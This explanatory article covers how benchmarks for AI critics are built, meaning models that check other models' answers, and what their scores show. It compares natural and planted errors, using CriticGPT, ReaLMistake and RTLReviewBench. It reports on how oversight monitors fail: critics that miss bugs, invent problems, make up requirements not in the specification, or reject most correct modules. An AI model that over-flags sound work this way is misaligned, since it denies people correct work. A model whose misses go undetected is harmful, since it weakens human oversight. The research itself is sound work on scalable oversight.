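# Testing AI critics on errors that models really made: how such benchmarks are built and what their scores can show

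## What is a critic benchmark, and what is it supposed to show?

An AI critic is a language model that reads a question and another model's answer, and reports whether, where and why the answer is wrong. The model that wrote the answer is called the generator. A critic benchmark is a fixed collection of such answers in which experts have recorded any mistakes they found. Researchers run a critic over the collection and count how often its reports agree with the experts' record, because they hope to use the critic later on answers that no expert has read.

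A recent example of such answers is the set of 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. They were written by an unreleased model and claim to solve 372 open problems in whole or in part. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at the frontier.

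Human readers are slow by comparison, and they cannot follow some of the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) expect the "finite supply of human attention" to fail to keep up with the work of separating good results from bad. They are hostile to automated proof in general, but a reader can accept their point about attention without sharing that hostility.

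Machine-checked certificates replace only part of the work of reading a proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the written paper, though Hansen thinks the code does reflect a different solution. Most scientific arguments and most code have no certificate, so somebody has to follow the reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its own research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

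Scalable oversight is the problem of how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check themselves. Researchers hope critics will make this much easier by pointing to flaws, since someone who could not vet forty pages of argument may still be able to see that one line fails. There is some evidence for this from easier tasks. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than they found unaided. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites findings that critics also invent problems, and that the outputs of larger models are harder to criticize. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

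A supervisor can check a flaw that a critic reports, but has nothing to check when the critic reports none. How far to trust the critic then depends on how often it misses flaws, which a benchmark can measure beforehand.

### Three things to ask of a critic

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6, and a generator answers in five steps:

1. There are 25 multiples of 4 up to 100.
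2. There are 16 multiples of 6 up to 100.
3. A number divisible by both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24, and there are 4 of those.
4. Counting each number once gives 25 + 16 − 4 = 37.
5. The answer is 37.

An expert reads this and writes a note: "The first error is at step 3. A number divisible by 4 and 6 need only be a multiple of 12. There are 8 of those, so the answer is 33."

At a minimum, a critic should say whether an answer is correct or flawed. The right verdict here is "flawed", but a critic could reach it by rejecting every answer it saw, or by objecting to step 2 with the false claim that there are 17 multiples of 6.

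In localization, the critic must name the step at which the reasoning first goes wrong, so the critic with the false complaint about step 2 now fails. But a critic could name step 3 for the wrong reason, for instance by claiming that there are five multiples of 24 up to 100. To catch that, the benchmark must also collect the critic's explanation, and someone must compare it with the expert's note. If the two describe the same flaw, they count as an explanation match.

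Recchia and colleagues observe that oversight experiments have mostly looked at whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less at whether they found the real problem. They argue that without evidence that judges found the real problem, there is less reason to expect good results to carry over to new material. This seems right, because the critic that miscounted the multiples of 6 reached the right verdict only because the answer happened to be wrong, and it would have raised the same objection to a correct answer.

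The word "first" in the definition of localization avoids a dispute over whether steps 4 and 5 are errors. Step 4, for example, is sound arithmetic on a wrong number. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, treats such cases as ambiguous and asks only for the earliest faulty step, or for −1 if every step is correct. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics, asks for a verdict on every step, so it needs a rule for these cases. It counts any step that derives from a mistake as incorrect. Under that rule, steps 3, 4 and 5 of our answer are all incorrect, while a ProcessBench label would record only step 3.

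### Misses, false alarms and balanced F1

A critic can pass something flawed or flag something correct. The miss rate is the share of flawed items that it passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags, where an item may be a whole answer or a single step. Either rate is easy to bring to zero without any skill, by flagging everything or by passing everything, so most benchmarks combine the two. Let C be the critic's accuracy on correct items (one minus the false-alarm rate) and F its accuracy on flawed items (one minus the miss rate). Then:

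balanced accuracy = (C + F) / 2

balanced F1 = 2 × C × F / (C + F)

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so it is never more than twice the smaller one. Zheng and colleagues chose it because it penalizes both critics that find fault everywhere and those that cannot find any.

A critic that passes 95% of correct steps and catches 10% of flawed ones has a balanced accuracy of (95 + 10) / 2 = 52.5%, slightly better than a coin toss. Its balanced F1 is 2 × 0.95 × 0.10 / 1.05, or about 18%. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, performed similarly when it judged single steps. Pandit and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 54.28% and a balanced F1 of 18.37%. Solving the two formulas for the two rates shows that the model passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the flawed ones.

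Balanced F1 treats the two rates symmetrically, which is convenient but means the score doesn't show which kind of error a critic tends to make. A critic that caught 95% of flawed steps and passed only 10% of correct ones would score 18%, the same as one that caught 10% of flawed steps and passed 95% of correct ones. Both rates should therefore be reported with the score.

The name "F1" can also mislead, because papers on critics use it for different measures. Ordinary F1, as most of machine learning uses it, is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of positive items that a system finds) and precision (the share of the items it calls positive that really are). It therefore depends on which class counts as positive, and the papers differ on this. Pandit and colleagues count correct steps as positive, while *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study of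 critics on hard physics questions, counts answers that contain an error. *MPBench* (2025) averages an ordinary F1 with a "negative F1", which it credits to ProcessBench, although ProcessBench's own "F1" is the harmonic mean of C and F.

The difference can be very large. Imagine 1,000 steps, of which 900 are correct and 100 flawed, and compare the critic from the example with one that passes everything and one that tosses a coin:

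| Measure | Critic in the example | Passes everything | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 86.5% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 52.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Balanced F1 | 18.1% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary F1, correct steps positive | 92.7% | 94.7% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary F1, flawed steps positive | 12.9% | 0% | 16.7% |

The same critic therefore has an F1 of 93% or 13%, depending on which class counts as positive, and a reader may have to search the methods section to find out which one does. Balanced F1 is the same whichever class is positive. From here on, the error is the positive class, so a false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a missed error.

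Scores on different tasks are not comparable either, even when the measure has the same name. In localization, a flawed answer counts towards F only if the critic names the right step. A critic that picked a step of our five-step answer at random would be right one time in five. On the answers that Pandit and colleagues collected, GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 89.5% for judging whole answers and 69.7% for naming the first faulty step.

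### Natural, semi-natural and planted errors

A natural error is a mistake that a generator made while trying to answer the question, without being asked to make one. For example, one item in ProcessBench asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The generator, a small open model called Qwen2-7B-Instruct, correctly reduced 568° to 208°. It then claimed that the cosine of an angle equals the cosine of 180° minus that angle. This has the sign wrong, and the annotators marked that step as the first error.

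To collect semi-natural errors, researchers create conditions that make mistakes likely and let the model make its own. Recchia and colleagues had two models argue for both answers to 113 two-choice questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Half of the arguments therefore had to defend the worse answer, and experts went through them sentence by sentence to identify the errors.

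A planted error is one that a person, a program or a model puts into an answer on purpose. *DeepFact* (2026) altered sentences from AI-written research reports to make them false, then hid them among the claims that PhD-level specialists were checking. This tested the specialists, but the same method works for AI critics. Researchers who plant errors also avoid an open-ended search for them, because they only need to confirm that their own change made the sentence false.

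These classes correspond closely to those that Belikova and Rykov (2026) use in *Mycelium*, a study of benchmarks for detecting false statements by language models. The borders between the classes are not always clear. In another dataset from Recchia and colleagues, a model drafted arguments for wrong answers and experts then rewrote most of the drafts to make the errors harder to spot, so a semi-natural error could become a planted one. A benchmark can also contain several classes. *OptArgus* (2026), which concerns mathematical models of optimization problems, combines clean and planted cases with 6,292 natural ones, which 13 language models produced on the same 484 problems.

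### From a score to a claim about oversight

Suppose a critic catches 80% of the flawed answers in a benchmark and flags 5% of the correct ones. These scores measure its performance only on answers that experts have already marked, and nobody needs a critic for those. A company or regulator would like to conclude that the critic will do about as well on the errors of the model it is meant to oversee.

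Statistics supports only the first part of that step. Yeadon and colleagues, for example, repeatedly resampled their 79 questions at random to see how much the scores would vary. The resulting interval accounts for chance in which similar questions were chosen, but not for a different generator, subject or way of using the critic. Belikova and Rykov make the general point that a score belongs to the pair of detector and benchmark, not to the detector alone. Applying the score to a new situation requires an argument, which can fail in four places.

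A critic benchmark can mislead if its flawed answers don't resemble those the overseen model will produce. Yeadon and colleagues warn that planted mistakes need not resemble real ones. Errors that models really made can also be unrepresentative. If they come from a weaker model than the one being overseen, and stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot, the measured miss rate will be too low.

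The labels can also be wrong, and a critic loses marks when it catches an error that the labellers missed. If the expert had overlooked the error in step 3 of the invented item and marked the answer correct, a critic that rightly objected would be scored as raising a false alarm. Such mistakes are most likely on hard questions. Zheng and colleagues found that even annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics became hesitant when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so they gave the annotators reference solutions to work from.

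The scoring method can undermine the conclusion drawn from a benchmark even when every label is right. A benchmark that records only verdicts gives full marks to the critic that miscounted the multiples of 6. Balanced F1 also weights the two accuracies equally, which may be far from what a supervisor wants. Someone checking code for a hospital would presumably accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, while someone sifting thousands of manuscripts might not.

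Finally, the setting changes between the benchmark and actual use. Benchmarks usually contain many flawed answers because researchers can't measure a critic without them. In use, flawed answers may be much rarer. If only 1% of 10,000 answers are flawed, the critic that catches 80% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones will catch 80 flawed answers and raise 495 false alarms, so about six in seven of its complaints will be groundless. The critic may also have different information. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight critics the same physics solutions with and without a reference answer that they described as known to be correct. With it, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. The critics caught more of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but there was no evidence that they got better at finding faulty reasoning behind a right one. Open problems have no such reference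 answer, so the lower figure is the relevant one for them.

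## Why use errors that models really made when errors can be planted?

Planting errors spares researchers an open-ended search for them, so the extra work of collecting natural errors needs a justification.

### The case for natural errors

The most important argument concerns the mix of errors. Suppose that every flawed answer contains one error, that errors of type k make up a share pₖ of a generator's errors, and that a critic misses a share mₖ of them. The critic's miss rate on that generator is then:

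miss rate = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ + …

A critic that misses 5% of arithmetic slips and 60% of unjustified assumptions would miss 32.5% of the errors on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. If 90% of the generator's errors in use are unjustified assumptions and the rest are arithmetic slips, the critic would miss 54.5% of them. People who plant errors have to choose the share of each type, usually without data on the right shares. In a collection of natural errors, the generator determines the shares, though they will match those in use only if the questions do too.

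Another argument for using natural errors is that critics may find them harder to catch. Language models write by choosing likely continuations, so a wrong step tends to be one that the generator rated as plausible given the text before it. The critic is also a language model, often trained on much the same text, and may rate the same step as plausible. Planted errors don't necessarily share this plausibility. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of critics for chip designs, offers this difference as a possible reason why its critics missed real bugs more often than planted ones.

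Editing can also leave traces. In a correct answer to the earlier example, one line identifies the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 as multiples of 12 and counts 8 of them, and the next line subtracts 8. Suppose someone plants an error by changing only the first of these lines, to "multiples of 24, and there are 4 of those". The answer then counts 4 numbers but subtracts 8, and a critic can flag the mismatch without knowing anything about common multiples. A generator that made the mistake itself would have gone on to subtract 4, so its answer would be consistent.

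Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, looked for such traces in their benchmark, for which a model wrote 1,164 contradictions into 257 AI conference papers. Human raters examined 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% fit poorly with the neighbouring sentences, but only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Some of the poor fit is hard to avoid, since a contradiction is bound to disturb the passage around it.

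The last argument is that somebody has to think of an error before planting it, and models may make mistakes that nobody would think of. There is some evidence of this gap for human errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) made test items by swapping words in correct text, and then collected 147 real errors from published corrections, keeping only those that a word swap could repair. GPT-5.4 still did substantially worse on the real errors than on the swapped words. The researchers think this is because real errors often depend on background knowledge and on more complex patterns than their swaps covered.

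This argument is weaker for narrow tasks. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used a program that inserts errors into worked multiplications. For each of 100 reasoning traces in which a model had miscalculated, the program generated 10,000 candidates for the wrong step. Nearly all of the model's actual errors appeared among the candidates, token for token. But a multiplication can go wrong in a limited number of ways, and the researchers had modelled the program on errors they had already observed. It would be much harder to write such a program for proofs in algebraic geometry, where even experts may not know what mistakes a new model typically makes.

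### The case for planting

An expert has to find a natural error before anyone can test whether a critic finds it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of how language models reason about software vulnerabilities, reports inserting known errors into valid reasoning because no ground-truth labels existed for reasoning errors. Planting helps most on hard material, where experts may overlook errors, because a planted error is on record even if no expert would have noticed it.

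Planting also lets researchers choose the type and difficulty of the errors. Teo and colleagues had a model map how the claims in each paper depend on one another, then placed contradictions at different distances from the main claims. AI reviewers caught fewer of the more distant ones. With natural errors, the researchers would have had to find enough mistakes at each distance. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares six ways of laying out a model's reasoning for human readers, and a fair comparison needs comparable errors in all six. The researchers considered natural errors too hard to control, so they inserted one error into each flawed trace and checked it by hand.

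Another advantage of planting errors is that each one comes with a correct version, the text before the edit. If a critic objects to both versions in the same way, it was not reacting to the error. Collections of errors that models really made usually contain correct answers to some questions and flawed answers to others, so a critic might appear to detect errors when it is detecting hard questions.

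Lastly, there may be too few natural errors to give a clear result. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) studies checkers that review an AI agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. It tests whether a checker catches more errors with a window of three than with a window of one. The researchers collected the agent's natural errors in two ways, which gave them 31 and 99 usable pairs. The larger window raised the catch rate by 9.7 percentage points on the 31 pairs (95% interval −3.2 to 25.8) and by 7.1 points on the 99 pairs (−1.0 to 15.2). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that the larger window makes no difference. This shortage of errors will become more common on ordinary tasks as generators improve.

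Some of these advantages are limited because researchers know which errors they planted but not which errors the text already contained. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors, five per document, and counted every complaint about anything else as a false alarm, even if it identified a genuine defect in the original text. Unless someone checks that the original text is free of errors, planting can measure a critic's miss rate but not its false-alarm rate.

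Someone who plants an error knows what was changed but doesn't necessarily know that the change is an error. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a model inserted errors into research papers, and the researchers checked 40 of these changes by hand. They judged 33 to be valid errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. Planted errors therefore still need some checking by experts.

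On balance, planting errors is the better way to find out what kinds of error a critic can detect and why, but estimating how often the critic will fail on a particular generator's work requires natural errors.

### Two early studies

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used both natural and planted flaws in the summary experiment mentioned earlier. Some summaries came from a model, some from people doing the task honestly, and some from people whom the researchers had asked to include a hard-to-detect flaw.

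On the model's summaries, labellers found something to criticize 54% of the time by themselves and 78% with the model's help. The model's critiques may have led them to real flaws or to false ones. The deliberately misleading summaries helped to show which, because their writers had recorded the flaw they intended. Labellers found that flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The writers also judged all the labellers' critiques of these summaries, and considered 73% valid without help and 71% with it, so the additional critiques were about as good as the others. The researchers could not have shown this as directly with natural flaws, because they had no independent record of what those flaws were.

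*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that mistakes models are prompted to make can't test error detection in realistic settings. Some teams had used such mistakes because models had become too good at simple tasks, such as grade-school mathematics, to make many errors naturally. Questions that require expert knowledge would have produced natural errors, but Kamoi and colleagues thought such questions would be too difficult for annotators.

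The ReaLMistake benchmark uses three tasks designed to be hard for models but possible for people to check. In the first, the model had to write a mathematics word problem that met several requirements. In the second, it had to check each part of a claim against a piece of evidence. In the third, it had to decide whether a factual question had an answer. GPT-4 made errors in about 62% of its responses and Meta's Llama 2 70B in about 80%. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the benchmark's 900 responses.

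The critics of the time did badly. On GPT-4's responses to the evidence-checking task, the better of two GPT-4 versions caught 12% of the flawed responses, while human experts caught 95.5% on a sample. Those models are now out of date, but the design still shows that errors models really made can come from artificial tasks. Kamoi and colleagues chose the tasks to make the models fail. For the third task, they had GPT-4 plant factual mistakes in the questions so that a model could go wrong by failing to notice them. The errors in ReaLMistake are therefore those that two models produced on three specially designed tasks, and their mix may differ a lot from what users of those models saw.

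### CriticGPT and OpenAI's defence of planting

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-argued defence of planting errors. At OpenAI, the team trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on problems in code that ChatGPT had written. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model learns to write outputs that the second one scores highly.

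Most of the training data came from a procedure called tampering. A contractor edited code from ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug, and wrote a note explaining the bug as if they had found it in a code review. In the paper's example, the original code creates n separate empty lists, and the edited code creates n references to a single list, so a change made through one reference appears in all of them.

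The contractor also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the research team and AI critics. They updated the critic twice during data collection, so some of the bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT. Finally, the contractor ranked their own note alongside three AI critiques of the edited code.

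OpenAI could have skipped the tampering and had contractors rank critiques of whatever ChatGPT wrote. McAleese and colleagues give four reasons for not doing so:

- Style affects which critique people prefer, so preferences may exaggerate how good a critic is.
- Contractors may be unable to check a critique that makes obscure claims.
- They may not notice an important problem that the critiques missed.
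- Many answers contain no severe problem, which makes them less useful for improving a critic.

Most of these difficulties arise because the contractors don't know what is wrong with the code. When a bug is on record, they can check whether a critique mentions it, which is much easier than judging whether the review is good. Contractors agreed with each other more about whether a critique caught the recorded bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained without tampered code also did much worse on both natural and planted bugs, although GPT-4 rather than human raters made that comparison.

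This is good evidence for planting errors in training data, but weaker evidence for planting them in a test. All four reasons concern getting a clear signal about which critique is better, and a test also has to show how often the critic will fail in use. McAleese and colleagues apparently recognized this, since they also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" used two test sets. Human Inserted Bugs contained code with planted bugs that had been kept out of training. Human Detected Bugs contained code that ChatGPT had got wrong by itself and that a contractor had already given a low score, with a clear explanation. People found the natural bugs easier, as raters more often judged human-written critiques of them to be comprehensive. The planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average, but they were not drawn from the errors that models naturally make.

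The difference in difficulty between the natural and planted bugs may be due more to how they were collected than to whether they were natural or planted. McAleese and colleagues point out that a person had already caught every natural bug in the set. The planted bugs came from contractors who were trying to get them past a critic. The result therefore doesn't show that natural errors are easy in general.

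Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of planted bugs to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time. For natural bugs, the paper's detailed results show that they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to humans' in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. Both figures round to 63%, which the paper's abstract gives as the preference over human critiques and OpenAI's post about the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives as the preference over ChatGPT's. These percentages measure preferences between whole critiques, so they don't show what share of the bugs CriticGPT caught.

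CriticGPT's lead over humans may be narrower on natural bugs simply because those bugs are easier for humans. The comparison with ChatGPT is more telling. Before the researchers added a search procedure that made CriticGPT's critiques longer, it did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. They explain that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The critic had adapted to the mix of errors that contractors chose, and a test made only of planted bugs would not have revealed this.

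Training on planted bugs carried over to natural errors to some extent. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside its critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received ratings that low. The two groups of answers are not quite comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the first, but it was evidently finding real errors that a person had missed.

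A less encouraging experiment used difficult programming-competition problems, whose solutions can be checked with a test suite. The researchers sampled many solutions from ChatGPT and paired one that passed with one that failed. An automatic test can therefore be used to match a natural error with something close to a correct version, though the two solutions may differ in more than the error. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code, and critiques from an early critic model did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the setup was unfair to the critic, because ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce each correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt to criticize it.

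"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" lists as a key limitation that planted bugs differ from natural ones. It suggests training models to insert the bugs, which might produce mistakes closer to those that models normally make.

### How researchers plant errors now

For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used models to plant errors in experiment designs rather than in code. They began with prominent papers from three machine learning conferences. For each experiment selected from these papers, a model extracted the facts about its design and wrote them up as a proposal. It then planned a methodological flaw and edited the proposal to include it. One type of flaw gives a method access to information from the test data. The median proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes 2% of the text.

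Model-based checks then removed pairs if the edit did not really change the experiment, if a reader could not detect the flaw without the source paper, or if odd phrasing gave the edit away. To make the benchmark harder, the researchers also dropped pairs that a group of models could solve. This left 1,858 pairs.

The critic sees the original proposal and the edited one and has to pick the sounder. Each pair is shown in both orders, and the critic gets credit only if it picks correctly both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. Claude Opus 5, a model that Anthropic released in July 2026, succeeded on 77.9%. This format avoids the problem of errors that were there before the edit, because they are normally in both versions and the edited one only has to be worse.

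A supervisor normally has one proposal to judge and no sound version of it for comparison. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each proposal separately, every model's accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points lower than its average over single presentations of a pair. They conclude that their main results overstate how well the models would do in practice.

They also recruited people with graduate training in machine learning to check a sample of the pairs, and estimated that 86% of the benchmark is valid. For most of the pairs they rejected, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but considered the result a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. Only 52 of the 79 pairs that the three strongest models tested had all failed were valid. Some of the best critics' apparent failures are therefore probably due to invalid pairs, and this share may grow as critics solve more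 of the valid ones.

Ebadian and colleagues caution that nobody knows how often flaws like those in their benchmark occur in real proposals, and that the benchmark doesn't measure whether models introduce such flaws when they design experiments themselves. A critic could do well on it and still miss most of the flaws in an AI researcher's own proposals, if those flaws are of other kinds.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used a simpler procedure. With help from Claude, Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and counted how many of the errors AI reviewers found. They came from a list of 62 types, based partly on existing checklists for research quality. The first set of errors was so basic that the models immediately found nearly all of them. Litvak made the next sets harder by deleting text as well as altering it, for example by removing the sentence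 that explained how a study calculated its main outcome.

GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71 of the 100, and the weakest system, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven that none of them found were all deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Planting can reveal such misses, because experts labelling natural errors might easily have overlooked the same omission, and then no critic could have lost marks for missing it.

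GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. Most of them concerned something other than a planted error, and nobody checked whether those comments were right, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. Litvak also notes that *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* reports a very similar result, in which its best configuration found 71.6% of planted errors across eight fields. This agreement is some reassurance about the method, but both tests used planted errors, so their results may not hold for natural ones.

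Litvak says the most important limitation is that it is unknown how well the results carry over to errors that occur naturally in papers. The planted errors may not resemble real ones, in which case the miss rates mₖ are wrong. The shares pₖ are probably wrong too, because Litvak spread the planted errors evenly over the categories and the frequencies of real errors are unknown.

One possible fix would be to run the best AI reviewers on unaltered papers, count the errors they find of each type, and adjust each count for how often the reviewers miss planted errors of that type. If they catch only 10% of planted errors of some type, for example, the count for that type would be multiplied by ten. Litvak doubts that this would work yet, because it gives no estimate for types of error that no system can catch. It also assumes that AI reviewers catch natural errors of a given type as often as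 planted ones, which only a direct comparison can establish.

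## Do critics perform differently on real and planted errors?

*RTLReviewBench* provides the most direct comparison, using chip designs. Engineers write a chip's logic in a language such as Verilog and can simulate it long before the chip is made. A critic that found bugs just by reading the code would reduce the amount of simulation needed.

The benchmark has 114 pairs of short Verilog modules. Both modules in a pair are meant to meet the same specification, but one passes a set of simulated tests and the other fails them. In 97 pairs, the fault is a real mistake by Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of open coding models. In the other 17, engineers planted the fault by hand. The critic sees the specification and only one module from the pair, then gives a verdict with a short reason.

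For 42 of the designs with a real model bug, the researchers also had a mutant, a correct module with one small change made automatically. Some mutants have one operator swapped for another, and others have the two outcomes of a conditional expression exchanged. The researchers could therefore compare how critics do on real and planted bugs in the same designs.

Twelve critics judged all 42 designs, which gives 504 judgements of real bugs and 504 of mutants. The critics missed 28 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 mutants (1.8%):

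| Critic | Real bugs missed (of 42) | Mutants missed (of 42) | Correct modules not passed (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (thinking) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4 | 13 |
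| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 1 | 23 |

The last column comes from the run with the real bugs, in which the critics failed to pass 22.0% of the correct modules. In the run with the mutants, they failed to pass 20.6%. Both runs used the same correct modules, so the difference is presumably due to variation between runs.

### How solid is the gap?

The paper's significance test gives p < 0.001 for the difference in misses, but it treats the 504 pairs of judgements as independent. They come from only 42 designs, and a critic is more likely to miss a bug that another critic missed. Llama 3.3 70B made 9 of the 28 misses on real bugs, and the other eleven critics' 19 misses could in principle involve as few as three designs. Resampling designs rather than judgements would account for the dependence between judgements of the same design.

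No critic's accuracy differed significantly between the two sets once the researchers corrected for running twelve tests. The critic that came closest to a significant difference, o4-mini, made six fewer mistakes on the set with mutants, but three of those six were on the correct modules, which were the same in both sets.

But the direction of the gap is fairly consistent. Ten critics missed more real bugs than mutants, and only one missed fewer. Excluding Llama raises the ratio of missed real bugs to missed mutants from about 3 to almost 4. These real bugs were probably harder for the critics to catch than these mutants, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

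The gap also depends on the kind of mutant. Across the full set of 50 mutants, six of the ten misses were on mutants that exchanged the outcomes of a conditional. Critics missed these mutants 5.0% of the time, close to the 5.6% for real bugs, and never missed a mutant with swapped logical operators. The 5.0% is rough because only ten designs had exchanged outcomes, but a benchmark made entirely of mutants of this kind might have shown no gap.

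Changing one operator is about the crudest way to plant an error, and a person can plant better ones. One hand-planted fault is in a circuit that should store the last nine bits it received, shifting each bit one place when a new one arrives. The faulty code instead copies eight of the nine bits back to where they were. Claude Haiku 5.5, which had the joint highest accuracy in the study, judged this module correct and explained that it "holds the last nine inputs".

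The mutants may also have been easy because the critics remembered the original code. Each mutant is a near copy of a reference solution from VerilogEval, a public benchmark, and the researchers warn that these solutions may be in the critics' training data. A critic that had memorized a solution might notice the changed operator without working out what the circuit does. Memory would help less with the real bugs, which are in code that a model wrote itself.

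The pairs with real bugs could also contain a clue that the mutant pairs lack, because a model wrote the flawed module while the correct one is the reference solution. If the two differ in style, a critic might use style alone to guess which is flawed. A mutant has the same style as its correct partner. A cleaner test would use correct modules written by the same model as the flawed ones.

The gap might also be different for a newer generator. A newer model's bugs might be harder to find than Qwen2.5-Coder's, which would widen the gap, but *RTLReviewBench* has no bugs from stronger models to test this with.

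### Six bugs that were not bugs

The benchmark originally had 120 pairs. When the researchers examined modules that had failed only a small part of their tests, they found six whose logic was sound. Three had logic identical to the reference but contained an explicit delay, so their outputs arrived too late for the simulated clock. Another failed because the simulator skipped an event at the instant the simulation began. All twelve critics had called that module correct, which the original scoring counted as twelve misses.

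These six modules accounted for 59 of the 118 misses on the 120 designs. The three modules with delays also made the bugs from one generator, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder, look especially hard to catch. Most critics seemed to miss that generator's bugs 30–50% of the time, but all of those apparent misses came from these three modules. On its remaining bugs, nine of the twelve critics missed nothing.

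The researchers removed all six false bugs before comparing real bugs with mutants. Leaving them in would have made the gap look wider, because false bugs of this kind are more likely among the real failures. A model's own code can fail for reasons other than a mistake in its logic, whereas a mutant differs from a module that passes the tests by one known change, so that change must be the cause if it fails. The researchers checked by hand only the modules with few failed tests, so some false bugs may remain.

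### When a critic rejects almost everything

Over the 114 pairs, the critics rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. They misapplied Verilog's rules, objected to legal syntax, or made up requirements that were not in the specification. GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct modules. A critic that rejects so many modules will catch most bugs, real or planted, so its results can hardly show a difference between the two.

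GPT-4.1's low miss rate also depends on whether it gives its verdict before or after its reasoning. By default, critics had to write the verdict first, and in 15 responses a model gave one verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning first, GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. GPT-4.1 mini's miss rate rose from 2.6% to 14.0%.

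The comparison with mutants used only the default format. If the critics had given their reasoning first, the weaker ones would have had more misses to compare, and the gap could have been larger or smaller. Putting the reasoning first made little difference to the accuracy of the two best critics.

The researchers also audited the critics' explanations. For each of the 1,309 times a critic correctly flagged a buggy module, two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether the explanation named the real defect. A third model settled disagreements. A person then checked all 50 explanations that the models had marked as false claims and agreed with the models on 48.

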